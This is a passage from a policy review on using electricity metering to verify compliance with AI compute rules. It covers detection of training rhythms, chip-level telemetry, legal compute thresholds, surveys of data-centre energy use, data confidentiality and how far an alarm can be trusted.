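Many real runs may also be slower than the simulated ones. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives typical iteration times of 1–10 seconds, or cadences of 0.1–1 Hz. In the load model by Chaudhary and colleagues, the median iteration takes 3 seconds, and the range of cadences matches the frequencies at which a measured rack's power varied most. Based on that model, about 40% of runs would have a cadence below 0.3 Hz, outside the band the detector searches.

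A slow cycle with abrupt changes also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, and some of these would fall inside the band. But Kimpson and colleagues tested large runs only with cadences inside the band. They note that a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames. Longer frames would also make it harder to follow a cadence that changes quickly.

Training that isn't synchronous is harder to find. When the simulated chips kept only loosely to a common schedule, the three classifiers detected 47%, 59% and 100% of runs. If developers adopted methods in which chips rarely wait for each other, the rhythm could become too weak to detect at the site's meter.

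### Linking several sites

A shared rhythm might also show that several sites are working on the same run, which energy totals can't show. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) propose a method that uses the once-a-second readings grid operators already take at substations.

The method subtracts a 30-second moving average from each substation's load to remove slow changes such as those from cooling. It then calculates how much of the remaining variation the substations share. With three substations, the result is 1/3 if their loads vary independently and 1 if they move exactly together. The method also shows which substations contribute most to the shared pattern.

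The evidence so far comes from a simulator with three AI data centres. The method assumes that communication between the sites produces episodes lasting 10–30 seconds. In the rack measured for the load model mentioned above, the chips paused to communicate for only about 0.65 seconds, which is too short for one-second readings to capture reliably. A verifier with faster, synchronised meters at each site could look for shorter pauses, but this has not been tested.

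### Measurements closer to the chip

Researchers have tested chip-level methods on real hardware, and these can detect more than the cadence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and used the data to build a classifier to recognise training.

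The classifier's accuracy was 98.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. One reading a second would be too slow to follow a 1 Hz cadence, but the classifier has eight signals besides power. Its accuracy was above 99% on types of GPU that were absent from its training data.

Detection fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguises, which the researchers designed knowing how the classifier worked internally. Rahman and Tajdari also say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware, because the readings come from the chip.

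In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second. They used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

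The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's current when it updates the weights. The dip occurs because this step mostly moves data in and out of memory. The most effective disguise tested reduced detection to 48–88%, but adding a rule that looks for the dip raised it to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

A meter at the site boundary can't record as much detail as the probe. The useful part of the probe's signal extends up to about 20,000 Hz, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that server power supplies smooth out changes that happen in less than about 50 milliseconds. A pattern that repeats once a second still reaches the meter, but most of the finer detail is lost.

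*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe on an H200 to test instead whether the work matched what was declared. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything that differs, so it needs no examples of training. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one small model with 168 million weights.

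This approach confuses fewer harmless loads with training, as long as the operator declares those loads and the verifier has recorded them. If the recordings leave out a type of declared work, the detector raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious, but if someone has corrupted the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

| Method | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
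|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter, Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated sites | At least 96% of five-minute windows caught, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Chip's own readings, Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% caught |
| Current probe, Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy on new models | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
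| Current probe and declared work, Kimpson | One H200 | All 188 hidden periods caught, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows caught |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different workloads and disguises. For example, the operator in Rahman and Tajdari's study adapted the disguises to the detector, but the operator in Kimpson's study didn't.

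Fitting a probe to each of the illustrative site's 71,000 accelerators would be a very large job and would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. At one every 8.8 hours per chip, the site would have about 8,000 an hour. The per-chip rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate one hundred times lower would mean 80 an hour across the site.

A verifier could instead fit probes to a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used a tenth of the site's chips, 30 probes would have a 96% chance of covering at least one of them, as long as the operator couldn't tell which chips had probes. At the measured rate, those 30 probes would still produce about 80 false alarms a day, so the verifier would need a stricter test that combines evidence over hours, as the site-level detector does.

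## Which rules on AI compute metering could support

The fifth premise is that electricity readings can test compliance with the rule in question. Rules on AI compute differ in what a verifier has to show. Some limit the size of a data centre, others limit what the operator does with it, and most current laws apply to a single model. The table lists five things a verifier might need to show.

| What the verifier has to show | Total energy or power | Pattern of power use |
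|---|---|---|
| A large site exists | Narrows the search | Might pick out training sites among other steady loads |
| A site is switched off | Strong evidence | Adds little |
| Total computation stayed under a cap | Gives a loose upper limit | No help |
| No large training run took place | Rules out sites that are too small | Can raise an alarm |
| One model passed a threshold | Can only check a declaration | No help |

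### Thresholds in current laws

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". This total includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

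California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

The US executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. It also covered computing clusters with a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

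In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. A meter could help check those figures, but the laws in these jurisdictions mostly concern a model's total compute, which is the quantity a meter is least able to show.

### Limits on the size of a site

Proposed international agreements often limit computing capacity as well as training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require licences above one computing rate and prohibit anything above a higher one. The table converts their limits into IT load, using each chip's peak 16-bit speed and a load of 1.4 kW per H100 and 2.4 kW per GB200.

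| Peak rate (FLOP per second) | Rule | IT load with H100s | IT load with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | Licence, *A Narrow Path* | 0.14 MW | 0.10 MW |
| 10¹⁸ | Licence, *Keep the Future Human* | 1.4 MW | 0.96 MW |
| 10¹⁹ | Prohibition, *A Narrow Path* | 14 MW | 9.6 MW |
| 10²⁰ | Prohibition, *Keep the Future Human*; reporting, revoked US order | 143 MW | 96 MW |

A meter can check this kind of limit without an estimate of how many operations the chips performed. For example, if a site's IT load never rises above 9 MW, the site can't be running enough GB200s at full power to exceed 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The verifier needs to know which chips are installed, since H100s need about 50% more power to reach the same rate.

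Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can check a limit on chip ownership without knowing how anyone uses the chips, as long as there are no large undeclared clusters. But a meter would miss chips that are in storage or switched off, because they don't draw power, so an inspector would have to count them.

Legislators could avoid the conversion by limiting megawatts instead of FLOP per second. The limit would have to fall over time to keep the permitted computing capacity constant. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a limit of 100 MW would have to drop to 71 MW after one year and 36 MW after three. Operators who kept their old chips would lose capacity.

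### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. The verifier would search utility records for customers whose consumption is high and barely changes between day and night.

A 10 MW load, enough for about 10,000 H100s, is easy for a utility to see but harder to identify as AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, and EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A verifier could inspect a list of candidate sites that long, and satellite images would shorten it. In one test, a method for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

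Searching for undeclared sites that draw 0.1 MW is hopeless, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much. Rules with lower compute thresholds are therefore harder to verify, since smaller sites can reach them. At the illustrative site's rate, an undeclared 10 MW site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days, and a 1 MW site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

The strictest agreement in the comparison, which Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A search of utility records could not reveal a run of 10²² FLOP, because at the illustrative site's rate it would use 9.7 megawatt-hours, less than an average American household uses in a year.

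*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few factories can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

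### Keeping a site switched off

Metering is most convincing when compliance means a reading close to zero. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would require operators to switch off any hardware that inspectors couldn't otherwise monitor with confidence, and inspectors would continuously check that it stayed off.

When switched off, the illustrative site might still draw 0.3 MW for lighting, security and pumps. Even if all of that power secretly went to accelerators, they could perform only 3×10²³ FLOP in 40 days. The verifier would also need to meter any generators and batteries, but wouldn't need to correct for weather or know the exact energy used per operation.

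A rule that lets chips stay on but idle is harder to check than one that requires them to be switched off. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 whose idle power varied by about 33 W. Across 10,000 cards, that variation comes to 0.33 MW, enough to run about 825 of them at their full 400 W. The rule should therefore require the operator to cut the power.

A meter also can't show whether the chips are still in the building. An operator could move them to another site while the reading stayed near zero, so cameras or seals would have to detect any removal.

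### Caps on total computation

Suppose an agreement allows a site 10²⁶ operations every three months. A verifier would expect ordinary training on H100s to use 60 to 100 GWh for that many operations. A reading of 40 GWh would suggest that the site had stayed within its limit, if the operator were cooperative and used H100s.

Metering would not rule out a violation by a determined operator. Kimpson and colleagues' lowest figure for the energy of each added 16-bit operation on the A100 was 0.76 pJ. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations use only 21 GWh, not counting the rest of the server, and newer chips may need less. The limit on hidden computation, β, is loose for the same reason.

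Baker and colleagues conclude that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from its power draw. One of the methods they suggest instead uses the meter only to count chip-hours, the hours for which each chip was active. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

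At the illustrative site, a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 41% utilisation. If the verifier also assumes 41%, the declared run accounts for all of those chip-hours. But if the operator secretly achieved 54%, the run would take only 52 million chip-hours, leaving 17 million for undeclared work. At 54% utilisation, that is enough for another 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

To prevent this, the verifier could assume 54% for everyone, but an honest operator who achieved 41% could not then explain 24% of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. A rival state might not want to share such valuable knowledge.

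They also propose checking whether the power pattern fits the declared work, since a more efficient way of running that work might also change the pattern. However, they warn that an operator might be able to reproduce the expected pattern with fewer chip-hours, and they call for tests to find out.

### Prohibiting large training runs

Metered electricity can rule out sites that are too small for a large training run. At the illustrative rate, a site with an IT load of 1 MW would need 11 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is longer than its chips would last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes excluding sites that are too small, but warns that several could work together on one run. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw only 7 MW per site, and together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

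For larger sites, the verifier can combine the pattern of power use with the energy total. Suppose the illustrative site shows a steady training rhythm for 30 days and uses 72 GWh. If all of the load belonged to one run, the range of 60–100 GWh per 10²⁶ FLOP implies that the run used between 7.2×10²⁵ and 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. This is close enough to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to justify questions, but it doesn't establish whether the run crossed it.

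*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called it "likely difficult" to classify workloads by power use when a state is trying to evade detection. It said the task might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known workloads. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues give some reason for more optimism about synchronous training, but they don't solve the problem that permitted runs have the same rhythm as prohibited ones.

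### Assigning computation to one model

The EU, California and New York thresholds all apply to individual models, whereas a meter measures the electricity used at one site over a period of time. One model's computation can be spread across several sites and periods.

Suppose a developer uses 7×10²⁴ FLOP to train a model at one site, 2×10²⁴ to fine-tune it at another, and 1.5×10²⁴ to generate synthetic training data at a third. The total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The three sites' meters would record about 6.8, 1.9 and 1.5 GWh for this work, combined with the electricity used for anything else the sites ran. Generating the data is a form of inference, so the third site's power use might not show the rhythm of training.

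Using 20 GWh also doesn't show that a site trained any model with 10²⁵ FLOP, because the site could have used the electricity on failed runs and small experiments.

A meter can still help an auditor check a developer's records. If the developer declares that a group of racks performed 6×10²⁴ FLOP over 20 days, the racks should have used about 5.8 GWh at the illustrative rate. The developer would need to explain a submeter reading of 12 GWh. If all the sites a developer owned or rented had used only 5 GWh in a year, it would be hard to believe that the developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP that year. Both checks depend on a complete list of sites.

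Some ways of making a model more capable don't add to its training compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions transferring capabilities from a larger model and doing more computation when the model answers queries. A threshold on training compute wouldn't cover these methods, even with more accurate energy measurements.

### How verification proposals use power data

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without another country's permission, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices to measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation. Both can be right for different kinds of data. A spy might obtain monthly bills, but a verifier is unlikely to get ten readings a second from a sealed meter without the operator's consent.

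More recent proposals give power data a narrower role.

| Proposal | Use of power data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Converting a site's energy into approximate FLOP | May catch only large violations |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Checking equipment and helping to classify workloads | Classification is probably difficult against a state |
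| Baker and colleagues | Checking declared work at known sites | Needs substantial research and other evidence |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Coarse monitoring of facilities | Can't distinguish training from other intensive computing without more data |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Finding hidden sites and monitoring known ones | Hidden sites become hard to distinguish below about 10 MW |

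*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates coarse power monitoring as ready to deploy, which is reasonable for detecting a large load because facilities already have meters. It rates identifying a load as AI as feasible in the near term, but only in combination with other signals. The measures it considers most necessary for a treaty, such as counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of training, still need years of research.

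An agreement between the United States and China is the hardest case, because each side could use the resources of a state to evade the other's checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which takes such an agreement as its main example, says verification is likely to be feasible with enough political will and suggests that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten set out how a slowdown or prohibition might be enforced, but leave open how each country would confirm that the other was enforcing it at home. A meter that one government owns and reads wouldn't give the other government that confirmation, so the two sides would need instruments that both could inspect.

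No agreement in force appears to use electricity metering to check AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

### Energy reporting that already exists

Governments collect data on electricity use, mainly for energy policy and grid planning. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT capacity to report once a year, with IT energy listed separately from the site's total. This separation removes most of the need for a weather correction.

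US data are less direct. EIA (2025) describes ten electric power surveys, most of them annual or monthly, which collect data from companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity. Data centres are customers of those companies, so they don't normally respond to the surveys.

That may soon change. In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each for data on at least one site, including the site's energy sources and electricity consumption. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that EIA planned a mandatory survey.

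Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA published a proposal on 27 November for an annual survey of about 1,400 respondents with data centres of 1 MW or more. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the survey would start in 2027 and include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. It also says federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

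The table compares these sources with what a verifier needs.

| Data | Detail | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| EU reporting scheme | Annual, with separate IT energy | Checks a site's size and declared PUE |
| Existing EIA surveys | Mostly annual or monthly, from the electricity industry | Gives regional totals |
| Proposed EIA survey | Annual, by data centre | Provides a list of known US sites |
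| Meter for estimating computation | Hourly, for the IT load and all supplies | Limits the computation done in a given period |
| Meter for detecting training | At least two readings a second | Shows the training rhythm |

An annual electricity total omits most of the information needed for a training rule. The illustrative site's IT load uses 876 GWh a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP accounts for 11% of that. Annual figures also arrive late, since a run that ended in February would first appear in an EU report due 15 months later, in May of the following year.

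Monthly totals would be more timely, but still wouldn't distinguish training from inference. A survey could ask operators to report the two separately, which they could probably do from their job records. The results would be useful for forecasting demand, but as evidence of compliance the split would be another declaration that the metered total couldn't confirm. At the illustrative site, an operator could hide a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by reporting its 97 GWh as inference, and the total would stay the same.

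These surveys are probably most useful for providing a list of declared sites. If a utility's records showed a steady 20 MW load at an address missing from the list, a verifier could start by investigating that address.

### Confidentiality and control of the data

Even annual reporting can meet resistance. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers* (2026) reports that EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency mines under emergency powers in 2024, but stopped after two companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive. In a March 2026 letter published by Warren's office, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley argue that a 1974 law explicitly allows EIA to require data from major energy users. That authority concerns energy statistics, and it isn't clear that it would cover fast readings for checking AI training.

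Frequent electricity readings reveal much more than an annual total. They can show when a training run starts, how often it fails and how much of the site is idle. The length of each training iteration may also give a competitor clues about the model and the cluster. A rival state could learn from the readings which sites are most important to a country's AI industry.

A verifier doesn't need to take all this data away. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision. The operator could also inspect a random sample of the devices to confirm that they collected only what the agreement allowed.

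The meter could do most of the analysis itself, so the verifier might need only the day's energy and the detector's score. At ten readings a second, the meter would record 864,000 values a day. It could keep the full record under a joint seal for, say, 90 days, and the two sides could open it together after an alarm. At 4 bytes per reading, 90 days of readings would take up about 310 megabytes, so storage would not be an obstacle.

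This arrangement requires the verifier to know that the meter's software can't suppress an alarm, and the operator to know that it can't send out the full record. The verifier would also need extra access at the start to set the detector's threshold for that site.

Who holds the data also matters. A utility already has billing data, so it can supply energy totals at little cost, but it usually has no reason to store ten readings a second. A statistical agency depends on honest answers, and operators might become less candid if it passed their returns to an inspectorate. For an international agreement, a joint body would be easier for both sides to accept than either government's energy agency.

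### What an alarm justifies

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites, two of which are secretly running prohibited training. The detector catches 87% of violators and flags 0.1% of compliant sites. These rates come from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, so they are optimistic for real sites.

- Expected true alarms: 2 × 0.87 = 1.74
- Expected false alarms: 998 × 0.001 = 1.0

About 64% of alarms would be true. That is a good reason to inspect a site, but presuming the operator guilty after an alarm would be wrong more than a third of the time. The detector would also have a 24% chance of missing at least one of the two violators.

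The proportion of true alarms depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 20 violators instead of 2 | 17.4 | 1.0 | 95% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |
| Test restarted every day for 30 days | About 2 | 30 | 6% |
| 50 compliant sites run permitted training | 1.7 | 51 | 3% |

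The 0.1% limit on false alarms applies to one continuous test, so the verifier shouldn't restart the test each morning. Doing so would give each compliant site a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm every day.

Permitted training has the largest effect because the 50 sites in the last row really are training. The verifier could ask operators to declare such runs in advance, and could then check those runs separately. If operators did so, an alarm at a site that had declared only inference would be much more informative.

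Baker and colleagues describe several ways a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence. It could first ask the operator for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, for example by checking more samples of its declared work. If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read the operator's code.

An independent check can sharply increase the share of alarms that are true. Suppose an inspection confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. Of the 1.74 true alarms, 1.57 would remain, along with 0.02 false alarms, so about 99% of confirmed alarms would be true. This improvement depends on using different evidence, because an inspector who only looked at the same power readings again would probably repeat the mistake.

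Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the verifier could demand that an operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A meter could confirm the shutdown. At the $2 an hour they assume for an H100, a pause would cost the illustrative site about $3.4 million a day, or $24 million a week. A pause would be hard to justify if the only evidence were an alarm with a 36% chance of being false, unless the suspected run posed an immediate danger.

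They also mention imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, to deter an operator from committing many violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. A single alarm would also be a poor basis for that. Repeated alarms would be a better basis if the verifier had checked the site for harmless causes.
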